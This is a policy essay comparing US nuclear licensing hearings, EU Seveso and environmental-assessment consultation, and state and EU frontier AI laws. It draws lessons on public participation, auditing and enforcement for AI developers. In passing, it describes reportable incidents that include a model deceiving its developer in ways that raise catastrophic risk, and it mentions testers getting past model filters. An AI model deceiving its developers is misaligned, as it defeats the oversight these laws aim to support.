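NRC staff no longer have to compile and update a hearing file, the collection of documents about a case. In March the agency reasoned that most of these documents were already on its website and that people could request sensitive ones separately. The company's lawyers can easily find the public documents, but a resident who has never used the agency's database has to work out for herself which ones matter.

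Her petition must now also name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether she is complaining of an omission or of inadequacy. The redrafted Oak Hill contention already cites the emergency planning rule, so she would need only to add that it concerns an omission. If she later argued that the company had provided too few buses, she would label that complaint as one of inadequacy. The NRC did not change the test for standing. These modest additions could prevent arguments about what a vague petition means, but they also give an inexperienced petitioner two more ways to make a mistake.

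### What the NRC dropped after comments

The NRC's abandoned plan would have let only lawyers represent groups. A resident could still have spoken for herself, but a neighbourhood association or a county government would have needed an attorney. Officials complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedures, filed documents the rules did not allow, and made arguments a board had no power to consider. They expected groups to pay for lawyers by spending less on other work.

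The NRC also dropped a plan to make companies answer every proposed contention with evidence and sworn statements before the board decided whether to admit it. Opponents could have replied with evidence of their own. Hearings would then have been shorter, because both sides would already have set out their cases. But the NRC acknowledged that, because boards reject most contentions, companies would have spent money rebutting many claims that would never be heard, and that the board could not have used that evidence when it ruled on admission.

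In the same proposal, the NRC asked about a more radical alternative, in which a person with standing would submit comments on a licence and receive a decision on them without having to pass the contention tests. This would have removed the barrier that intervenors resent most, along with most of the trial-type procedure. The agency kept contentions in the final rule.

### How the NRC arrived at $51.7 million

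The NRC published an estimate with its March proposal that the changes would save $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030. Officials expected people to request hearings in 15 cases a year, or 75 over five years, and about a third of those cases to reach an evidentiary hearing. They estimated how many hours each participant would spend on an average case before and after the change, then multiplied the difference by an hourly cost.

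| Who does the work | Hours per case before | Hours per case after | Cost per hour | Saving over 75 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff taking part in the case | 4,150 | 3,050 | $158 | $13.0 million |
| Licensing boards, their support staff and the office that drafts appeal decisions | 4,700 | 3,450 | $158 | $14.8 million |
| The company | 3,925 | 3,300 | $459 | $21.5 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | A mix of legal, engineering and support rates | About $2.3 million |

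The company's saving, for example, is 625 hours × $459 × 75 cases, or $21.5 million. The petitioners' saving is the total minus the other three rows. The government and the companies would therefore receive about 95 percent of the benefit.

The NRC concedes that much of this is guesswork. It had limited records of its own staff's hours and none of anyone else's. It assumed that a company spends slightly less time than the staff and that a petitioner spends half as much as the company. It also assumed that the ban on non-lawyers and the early argument on the merits would be in force, so the estimate does not describe the rule it finally adopted.

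The $51.7 million estimate covers only hours of work. On these figures, the change cuts a company's cost for an average contested case from about $1.8 million to $1.5 million, a small saving on a project that may cost billions. The estimate omits the value to the owner of starting up a reactor earlier, which is probably far greater, and the cost of any mistake that an intervenor might have caught. The economic case against hearings therefore depends mainly on delay.

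The reformers may have weakened the argument for abolishing contested hearings. Pociask promised that a contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", because it will finish no later than the staff's review. If he is right, hearings will no longer delay licences, and anyone who still wants to abolish them will have to argue from the cost of staff and lawyers.

### From a late check to an early public meeting

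Critics had a stronger case against the mandatory hearing because it took place even when nobody objected. The NRC began its changes with *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 May. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the rule removed regulations calling for specific environmental findings at these hearings. The policy statement of 8 June then changed the purpose of the hearing. The new format applied at once to applications already under review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026).

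Under the policy, the NRC's staff hold the hearing near the proposed site about 30 days after docketing. A trained facilitator from the agency runs it, with at least one senior official present. The staff and the company speak for no more than an hour in total. The public then has up to three hours to speak in turns of up to five minutes, enough for about 36 people to take a full turn. Staff answer what they can on the spot and put other answers in a published summary. People have two more weeks to send written comments.

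Many more people can take part in this than in the old hearing, where the public could only read the documents. A speaker doesn't need standing, a contention or a lawyer. She can mention Oak Hill School in the first weeks of the review, when the staff can still ask the company about it. The NRC also expects its engineers to have more time for the review once they no longer have to prepare for a second examination at the end.

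The public loses an examination of the staff's review by people who did not carry it out. The staff now decide for themselves what to do with the public's comments, which they are to "consider and incorporate" as appropriate. People at a meeting held a month after docketing can't point out errors in a review that the staff have not written yet. Three Mile Island Alert objects to the policy because it removes this check.

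The agency replies that the law never required a check of the staff's work and that circumstances have changed since 1957. Unlike the AEC, the NRC has never had the job of promoting nuclear power. The industry has 94 working reactors and decades of experience, and the public can read applications and safety reviews online. The agency adds that its staff consult the commissioners and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, when a review raises significant new questions.

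Two developments make this answer less convincing. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's role, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports. The agency is also losing staff faster than normal, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A second look would be more useful when the reviewers have less experience.

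The NRC adopted the June policy without asking for public comment. It argued that it had done the same for several earlier changes to the format, and that people could take part in each hearing under the new one. A bill in Congress, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, would go further and remove the requirement to hold uncontested hearings at all (Exchange Monitor, 2026). The NRC could still invite the public to a meeting, but section 189a would no longer require it to.

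Opponents who commented on the proposed rule for contested hearings have 60 days, until the beginning of January 2027, to ask a federal court of appeals to review the final version. They would have to overcome the 2004 decision that upheld informal hearings, but they could ask whether the new timetable leaves enough time for the cross-examination that the NRC promised the judges in that case.

### What the critics' reasoning implies for AI

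The argument against nuclear hearings depends on having an expert regulator. Critics can call a hearing repetitive because NRC staff have already reviewed the whole safety plan and can refuse the licence. No American agency does this for a frontier AI model before its release, so a hearing on an AI framework would duplicate little. Anyone who accepts the critics' reasoning should want a competent reviewer for AI before worrying about the burden of outside challenges.

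The NRC's reasons for dropping the late check also apply poorly to AI. The agency cited its separation from the work of promoting reactors, the industry's maturity and the public's access to documents. AI companies judge their own products, in a young industry, and decide most of what outsiders can read about their tests. By the NRC's own reasoning, an independent review of the finished assessment would be worthwhile.

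The critics' argument about speed is stronger. Even on the NRC's fastest track, a case may last nearly six months, and Anthropic plans a new Risk Report every three to six months. A hearing on a model would have to run alongside the company's testing, as reactor hearings now run alongside the NRC staff's review, and the regulator would need to see results before the testing was finished.

Under the NRC's tracks, a hearing on a reactor with a certified design is narrower because nobody can reopen the design questions that the agency has already settled. An AI regulator could save time in the same way by deciding once how well a model's filters must resist requests for help with weapons. Later challenges would deal only with whether a particular model met that standard. The biologist who noticed that a company had tested its filters only in English could then have a short hearing on a single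 question.

She would still need time or money. The NRC estimated that petitioners would spend about 1,650 hours on an average case, even under its faster procedure. That is more than nine months of full-time work for one person, and Anthropic would have published at least one more Risk Report before she finished.

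## Seveso, environmental assessment and the case for consultation backed by courts

A resident who objects to a chemical plant expansion in the EU can write to the authority before it decides, in her own words and without needing a lawyer or 1,650 hours. The authority then has to explain in public what it did with the comments it received. If it skips one of these steps, she can ask a court to set the decision aside.

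Supporters of consultation backed by courts think it serves people better than a trial before a board, partly because it happens when the plant is still a drawing and a tank is cheap to move. By the time a licensing board hears evidence, the design is usually settled. Consultation also lets more people take part, since hundreds can write letters while only a few intervenors get a contention admitted. The authority's engineers then assess the engineering, and judges check whether the authority followed the law.

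The European system is based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. It gives the public the right to get information, take part in decisions and go to court in environmental matters. Seveso III applies all three rights to chemical sites. The European Commission describes the directive's rules on each as tighter than those of earlier versions.

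### Reading the safety report

Article 14 of the European Union's Seveso III directive, formally *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), requires some basic facts about every site to be permanently available, including online, such as what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds and when inspectors last visited. Near upper-tier sites, those with the largest stocks, everyone likely to be affected by a major accident must also receive safety instructions at least every five years without asking, as must schools, hospitals and neighbouring plants. People have to request the safety report and the inventory of dangerous substances.

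Under Article 22 of the European Union directive, an operator can ask the authority to keep parts of the report private on grounds such as public security or commercial confidentiality. The authority decides, and it can also withhold passages on its own initiative. The public must then get an amended version that describes at least the general hazards of a major accident and its potential effects on health and the environment.

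*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) summarises workshops in 2022 at which inspectors from 25 EU countries compared how they inform the public. Countries typically have a separate public version of the safety report without confidential data. Technical experts generally write the public information, and Struckl and Wood doubt that lay readers can understand it. They also describe a choice between transparency and giving less detail "so as not to frighten the public too much". No law requires anyone to check whether the information is effective.

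In roughly two-thirds of the countries, the operator's analysis determined which people counted as likely to be affected, so the company that creates the danger often helps decide whom to warn about it.

The European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022 and relies mainly on reports from national governments. In 2022 the EU had 11,059 Seveso sites, about 43 percent of them upper-tier. Basic facts were permanently available for 96 percent of all sites. Authorities or operators had actively provided safety instructions for 96 percent of upper-tier sites, up from 91 percent in the previous period.

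Four percent of the 11,059 sites is about 440, although the Commission found that some of the gaps were reporting mistakes. Four percent of the roughly 4,750 upper-tier sites is about 190. Good information doesn't guarantee good preparation. In 2022, 21 percent of off-site emergency plans had not been tested in more than three years, the longest interval the directive allows. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic.

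These figures measure whether information was available. The Commission's report has no figures on how many people requested a safety report or how many consultations took place, so it cannot show whether the right to comment works as well as the right to read.

### What the public can comment on

Seveso III generally lets residents comment only on new projects, not on a plant's safety report. Article 15 requires an early opportunity for the public to give an opinion when someone plans a new site, when an operator plans a significant modification, or when a new development near a site, such as housing, could increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. The public must also be able to take part in drawing up general plans covering these matters, such as plans for where hazardous sites may go.

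An operator must review its safety report at least every five years, but nobody has to consult the neighbours about the review. A resident who doubts a figure in the report can complain to the authority, and inspectors must investigate serious complaints. However, Article 15 gives her no right to a published answer.

The safety report can still matter in a consultation. When a project requires consultation, the authority must make available the main reports and advice it already has, as national law provides. People can then comment on their contents.

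The authority must announce the project early, name the office that will decide and give the timetable for comments. People must be able to comment before the decision, and the authority must take the results "duly into account". Afterwards it must publish the decision, the reasons for it and an explanation of how it used the comments. In American reactor licensing, by contrast, only an intervenor with an admitted contention can count on a reasoned ruling on an objection.

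### Going to court

Under Article 23 of the EU's Seveso directive, anyone who requests a safety report can challenge the authority's refusal or failure to respond. For projects under Article 15, members of the public concerned can use the review procedures in Article 11 of Directive 2011/92/EU, the EU law on environmental impact assessment.

An environmental impact assessment examines a project's likely effects on people, nature, water, air and climate, and the authority must complete it before giving permission. The company writes a report, and the public and other authorities comment on it. Large integrated chemical works always need an assessment. For many smaller projects and extensions, the authority first does a short check, called "screening", of whether significant effects are likely. Since a 2014 amendment, the company's report must also cover the risk of major accidents, and it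 can reuse material from the company's Seveso documents.

Article 11 lets people challenge both the procedure and the substance of a decision before a court or another independent body. Each country decides whether a person must show a sufficient interest or the impairment of a right, and recognised environmental groups qualify under either test. The review must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

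### A second chlorine tank

Suppose the operator of an upper-tier plant keeps 40 tonnes of liquid chlorine in one tank and wants permission to add an identical tank beside it. A resident lives 900 metres away. The authority decides that the extension needs a full environmental assessment and a Seveso consultation, and combines them.

The authority posts a notice online and in the town hall. The resident doesn't get a personal letter, so she has to notice the announcement herself. She has at least 30 days to comment on the company's environmental report. The authority also consults other public bodies, such as the environmental agency and the municipality, and it would have to inform a neighbouring country if a cloud could cross the border. The resident can read the advice the authority has received and request the safety report, without any confidential passages.

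She finds that the company based its cloud calculation on a 40-tonne leak from one tank, although a drawing shows a pipe connecting the two tanks. She writes that a single leak could release 80 tonnes. Her letter doesn't have to cite a regulation or include an expert's opinion.

The authority could require a valve that closes the pipe automatically, or it could approve the original design and explain why both tanks cannot empty at once. Either way, it has to publish its reasons and say how it dealt with the comments. Her chances in court depend mostly on what the authority did.

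| What the authority did | Her chances in court |
|---|---|
| Approved the tank without a public notice | Strong, because she lost her chance to comment before the decision |
| Released the cloud calculation only after the comment deadline | Good, unless the court finds that earlier release would have made no difference |
| Wrote only that it had "considered all comments" | Good, because it had to explain how it used them, though it may be able to repair the decision by adding reasons |
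| Explained that a tested valve separates the tanks | Weak, unless she can show that the valve does not exist or that the test does not support the claim |
| Accepted that 80 tonnes could escape, but judged the risk low enough | Usually weak, because judges rarely replace the authority's view of an acceptable risk, though they can check it against binding safety standards |

The second row reflects the EU Court of Justice's 2013 ruling in *Gemeinde Altrip*, a case about a flood scheme on the Rhine. The court held that national courts may leave a decision in place if it would have been the same without the procedural mistake, but they may not make the objector prove that it would have been different.

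If the resident wins, the judge normally annuls the permit but does not redesign the plant. The authority can then rerun the consultation, correct the mistake and approve the same tank.

### Where French law goes further

EU directives set a minimum, and France exceeds it in several ways. Under the French Environmental Code, a permit application includes a hazard study, France's version of the safety report. People can therefore comment directly on the study when a company wants to build a high-risk plant or substantially change one, although officials keep details that could help an attacker out of the public file.

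France also gives neighbours a permanent forum. After an explosion at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, parliament created local committees around the most dangerous plants. The committees that replaced them bring together residents, the operator, employees, local councils and state officials. Resident members can ask about a chlorine tank even when the company has no project awaiting approval, but the committee cannot order the company to change anything.

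In these cases, French judges can change a permit's conditions rather than only uphold or annul it, as is usual, so the judge in the chlorine case could add the automatic valve. This power narrows the difference between a European court and an American licensing board. Even so, a routine update of the hazard study does not by itself trigger a formal public consultation.

### The EU's plan for faster permits

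The European Commission's *Speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) proposed a regulation that would set a deadline for each step of an environmental assessment. Authorities would have 30 days to settle what the company's report must cover, 30 to 90 days to consult the public, 30 days to check that the file is complete and 90 days to reach a conclusion. With the longest consultation, these steps would take up to 240 days, not counting extensions or the time the company needs to write its report.

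An extension such as the second tank would normally get only a screening, within 45 days. It would need a full assessment only if it involved major works with environmental risks similar to or greater than those of the original project. The resident could argue that an identical tank meets this test, but the company would reply that adding one tank is not major works. The proposal does not cover Seveso III, so she would keep her right to comment on a significant modification even if the company won that argument.

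Article 6 of the proposal would have let countries stop people from raising an argument in court that they had not raised with the authority, provided that the authority had published the necessary information in time. Lawyers call this substantial preclusion. It would have encouraged people to speak up while the authority could still act on what they said. But if the resident had written only that she was worried about chlorine, and an engineer had pointed out the connecting pipe to her a month after the permit, she might not have been able to use the point in court. The rule would have made writing an ordinary letter almost as demanding as drafting an American contention.

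The EU Court of Justice had ruled against a similar German restriction in *Commission v Germany* (2015). National governments agreed in September 2026 to amend the new clause to make it fully comply with the Aarhus Convention, according to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026). The European Parliament's environment committee deleted the clause on 4 November in a text that passed by 36 votes to 35, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Snabbare miljöprövning vann med en röst* reports. The full Parliament also left it out of the position it adopted on 25 November, according to TASR's *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*. Parliament wants an overall limit of 300 days and at least 30 days for public comments, but still has to agree on a final text with the governments.

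The proposal could also weaken consultation by allowing tacit approval. Projects in favoured sectors, including data centres, may receive it if the authority misses a deadline, according to The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres* (2026). An authority that approves a project by staying silent gives no reasons and doesn't explain how it used public comments, so a judge would have little to review.

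Supporters of the changes argue that slow permits hold back the projects Europe needs most. Andrea Wechsler, a German conservative in the European Parliament, gave chip factories, medicines and transport as examples in dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. Among opponents, the European Environmental Bureau warns in *Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help* (2026) that Parliament's amendments would let some projects, including livestock facilities, go ahead without any assessment of their effects on the environment and the people who depend on it.

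The two sides also disagree about what makes permits slow. *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that an earlier draft of the governments' compromise did not address the main causes. Raphael Weyland of the conservation group Nabu blames a shortage of officials, too little digitalisation and poor coordination, according to dpa-AFX. The European Commission itself cites a lack of administrative capacity and digital systems as significant hurdles. If these are the main causes, shorter consultations will save little time, and a strict deadline could leave an understaffed office with less time to read the comments.

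### Environmental assessment in the United States

The American counterpart is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970 and was a model for environmental assessment laws elsewhere. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write a detailed environmental impact statement. NEPA applies to federal decisions, such as licensing a reactor or approving a railway, so it usually does not cover a chemical company that needs only a state permit for a new tank.

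In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA requires informed decisions but doesn't dictate their results, so the agency need not choose the least harmful option. Opponents can sue under general administrative law, arguing that the agency ignored an important effect or gave inadequate reasons. If they win, the agency can correct the statement and approve the same project.

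For decades, much of the public's role came from government-wide regulations issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality, an office in the White House. They required agencies to publish a draft statement, invite comments and respond to them. In February 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the Council announced it was withdrawing the regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the Council confirmed it in January 2026.

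Each agency now follows its own procedures, and several no longer promise to publish every draft for comment. The statute still requires an agency to ask for comments when it announces that it will prepare an impact statement. The public can therefore comment before the analysis exists but may not get to comment on the analysis itself, the same disadvantage as in the early public meetings that replaced the NRC's mandatory hearings.

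The Supreme Court also made lawsuits harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned railway, about 88 miles long, that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves railways, had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups argued that the board should have looked more closely at the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the pollution from refining the oil elsewhere. A federal appeals court agreed.

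All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, told judges to give agencies substantial deference on an impact statement's scope and detail. An agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, even if those projects are a foreseeable result of its decision. They added that a flawed statement isn't automatically grounds for cancelling an approval without reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project. The other three justices agreed on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway over what others did with the oil.

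American courts are now less likely to send a project back over a gap in the analysis. People who think consultation works only because courts enforce it have reason to worry about this decision. Its supporters see it as a correction to lawsuits that delayed useful projects for years without protecting anyone.

### When the authority listens and changes nothing

The resident may follow the procedure correctly and still receive a careful published explanation of why the authority is approving the tank. Article 15 does not prevent this, and supporters of hearings regard it as the main weakness of consultation, because the body that answers the objection also wants to finish the case. An authority that has already promised the town new jobs could find reasons to dismiss almost any objection.

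Defenders of consultation can reply that a hearing doesn't guarantee a different result either, since the NRC had not refused a power plant licence by Hansell's day. Intervenors sometimes won improvements to a plant, and a letter can do the same, because a company may prefer to add a valve rather than explain in public why it left one out. This effect is plausible, but the Commission's figures cannot confirm it.

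The duty to give reasons also limits what an authority can ignore. If it claims that a valve separates the tanks, an inspector can check, and a journalist can compare the claim with the drawings. The authority must publish later updates to its reasons, so it can't quietly replace a bad explanation with a better one. But this helps little when nobody outside the company has the data to check the authority's reasons. On a disputed pressure calculation, a licensing board with its own engineers can test the company's expert more thoroughly than anyone can by letter.

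French law gives public comments more weight without a trial. An independent commissioner runs a public inquiry and writes a reasoned conclusion for or against the project. If the authority approves the project against the commissioner's advice, opponents can get the approval suspended by raising a serious doubt about its legality, without also having to show the urgency that French courts normally require. An authority therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores a well-founded objection that has persuaded the commissioner.

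### A consultation duty for AI developers

Environmental assessment covers the buildings that AI companies use but not the models. In the EU, people near a planned data centre may be able to comment on its noise, water use or diesel generators. If one of them wrote that a model trained there might help someone make a biological weapon, the authority could probably disregard the comment as outside the scope of the assessment.

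A consultation law for AI would have an advantage over a system of hearings, because judges could enforce much of it without deciding whether a model is safe. Congress or the EU could require a developer to publish a draft of its safety framework, accept comments and explain how it used them before the new version took effect. The biologist could send a short comment about the English-only tests, and a court could check whether the company had answered it.

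The company would then be judging objections to its own plan, whereas under Seveso III a public authority answers them. A consultation with AI developers would need a similar public body, ideally one that can see the unpublished test results and has the power to demand changes. Otherwise the biologist might get an explanation of why English was enough and have no way to check it.

The law would also have to specify which harms the assessment covers. Many of the harms in frontier AI frameworks depend on what someone else does with a model, just as the pollution in *Seven County* depended on other companies' wells and refineries. If Congress copied NEPA's wording, a developer or regulator could argue that a weapon built by a user is as separate from a model's release as an oil well is from a railway. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can restrict what users do with a model, while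 the Surface Transportation Board had no control over oil drilling. Congress could settle the question by listing misuse among the effects the assessment must cover.

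## Current AI laws and the case for published plans, auditors and public enforcers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. None of the three states licenses models or consults the public on a company's plan. Supporters of these laws think outsiders don't need a hearing, because incident reports, whistleblowers and auditors will expose a company that breaks its promises, and a public official can then act for everyone.

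### Why supporters trust publication

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 and asked a panel of experts for advice. The panel published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, the report's principles included basing AI policy on empirical research and making AI systems more transparent. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that builds on the report.

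Legislators gave their reasons for SB 53 in its opening section, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust", and called whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" key instruments. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

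In this argument, publishing a safety framework turns a company's intentions into commitments it can be held to. Researchers can compare the framework with the company's report on a new model, and employees know whether the tests took place. Either can report a suspected problem to the attorney general, who can investigate and sue. The company can release its model without waiting for a hearing. Because the attorney general acts for the whole state, nobody has to prove that a model threatens them more than anyone else. Sensitive test results can stay with officials and auditors.

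The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to disclose facts about their business but leaves investors to judge whether the shares are a good investment. Investors who dislike what they read can decline to buy, and they can sue if a company misled them. The AI laws are weaker in this respect, because people who dislike a frontier AI framework are exposed to the model anyway, and these laws don't let them sue over the framework.

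### What an outsider can do under the state laws

The three statutes share much of their wording. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage risks from using their models internally. They must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons, so a change can take effect up to 30 days before the public learns of it.

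When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments. The report must list the languages the model supports, which could be useful evidence for the biologist who noticed that a company had tested its filters only in English. The report must also give people a way to contact the company. She could use it to send her objection, but the company would have no duty to answer.

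She could also complain to the attorney general. If the framework promised tests in every supported language, the company would have broken it and the attorney general could sue. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the case would be much weaker. The laws require a company to describe how it approaches each topic but don't set a minimum standard for its tests, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

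Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The definition is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have qualified unless the model also deceived OpenAI in this way.

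The table compares these laws with California's two auditor laws and the EU's AI Act on the same four rights that people may have over a plant's safety plan.

| Law | See the plan | Comment on it | Contest it and get a ruling | Go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Through the company's contact channel, with no right to an answer | No | Only the attorney general can sue for penalties; safety staff can sue over retaliation |
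| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Through the company's contact channel, with no right to an answer | No | Only the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2027 | Model reports; from 2028 also the framework and a redacted audit report | Through the company's contact channel, with no right to an answer | No | Only the attorney general |
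| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Criteria for expert auditors and a public register of auditors | Groups may advise on audit standards; anyone may report an auditor's misconduct | No | No new right to sue |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | People could comment on drafts of the Code, but not on a company's plan | No, although companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission | No individual claim for damages under the Act; consumer groups may be able to seek an injunction |

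The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) state that they create no private right of action. Lawmakers added this clause to the Illinois bill by amendment, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. SB 53 has no such clause but allows only the attorney general to recover penalties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* concludes that none of the three laws gives private citizens a right to sue. All three leave existing legal remedies in place, so a person injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence case, but only after the harm has happened.

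A city cannot fill the gap by holding its own hearing. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The New York and Illinois statutes do require a hearing, but it is for the developer, before officials fine it for failing to file its registration details.

### What companies may keep secret

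All three states let a company remove information from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because details of how testers got past a model's filters could help someone else do the same. But the AI company makes the first decision about what to withhold, whereas under Seveso III a public authority does. The biologist, unlike a chemical plant's neighbour, has no right to challenge a redaction, though the attorney general could argue that the company hid too much to comply with the law.

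The public sees even less about models that a company uses only internally. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the state, usually every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, according to another California Legislature analysis. Companies' reports of safety incidents are exempt too. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

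Employees can partly make up for this secrecy. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the authorities that they reasonably believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. In California, an employee who is punished for reporting can sue, ask the judge to block the punishment while the case continues, and recover legal fees if she wins. Illinois leaves such cases to its general whistleblower law. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

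Whistleblower protections are valuable because staff know things that no outsider could learn from a redacted document. But they only help if someone inside the company recognises a problem and is willing to risk their career by reporting it. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections in SB 53, even though outside testers may do some of a company's most sensitive work.

### Who audits the companies

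Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a company follows its own framework. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes a similar point. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the law on 6 July 2026, described Illinois as a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

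The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

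An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised, which would be an improvement on a published framework that nobody checks. But if the company had promised tests only in English, the auditor could find full compliance even though nobody had answered the biologist's objection.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The statute bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to avoid offending the client. The attorney general might notice a lenient audit but routinely receives only the redacted report.

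Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety is too new a field to have many. MultiState thinks the delay until 2028 will give the field time to develop the expertise. California is trying to build the profession through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. He said the technology's scale and potential consequences "demand sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

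SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system passed an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel.

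From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to carry out audits that state law requires, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone may report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the state may investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both bills, described them as "a thoughtful and durable framework for advancing AI safety and accountability".

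The public has a small role in setting the standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". A consumer group could press for tests in many languages, but it could not ask the agency to rule on one company's tests.

### The European system

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives more power to the public enforcer. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most serious large-scale dangers, must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts with public input, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. They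 must publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. An official panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can lodge a complaint about that model's developer. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches they learn about through work.

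Ordinary residents have a weaker position. They can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Approved consumer organisations can also bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act that harm consumers' collective interests. Such a group might try to sue a frontier developer this way, but it would need to connect a failure in the company's safety work to consumers' interests. That would be easier if a chatbot had misled consumers than if a model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

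### Penalties and federal limits

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services that receives reports and writes rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours |
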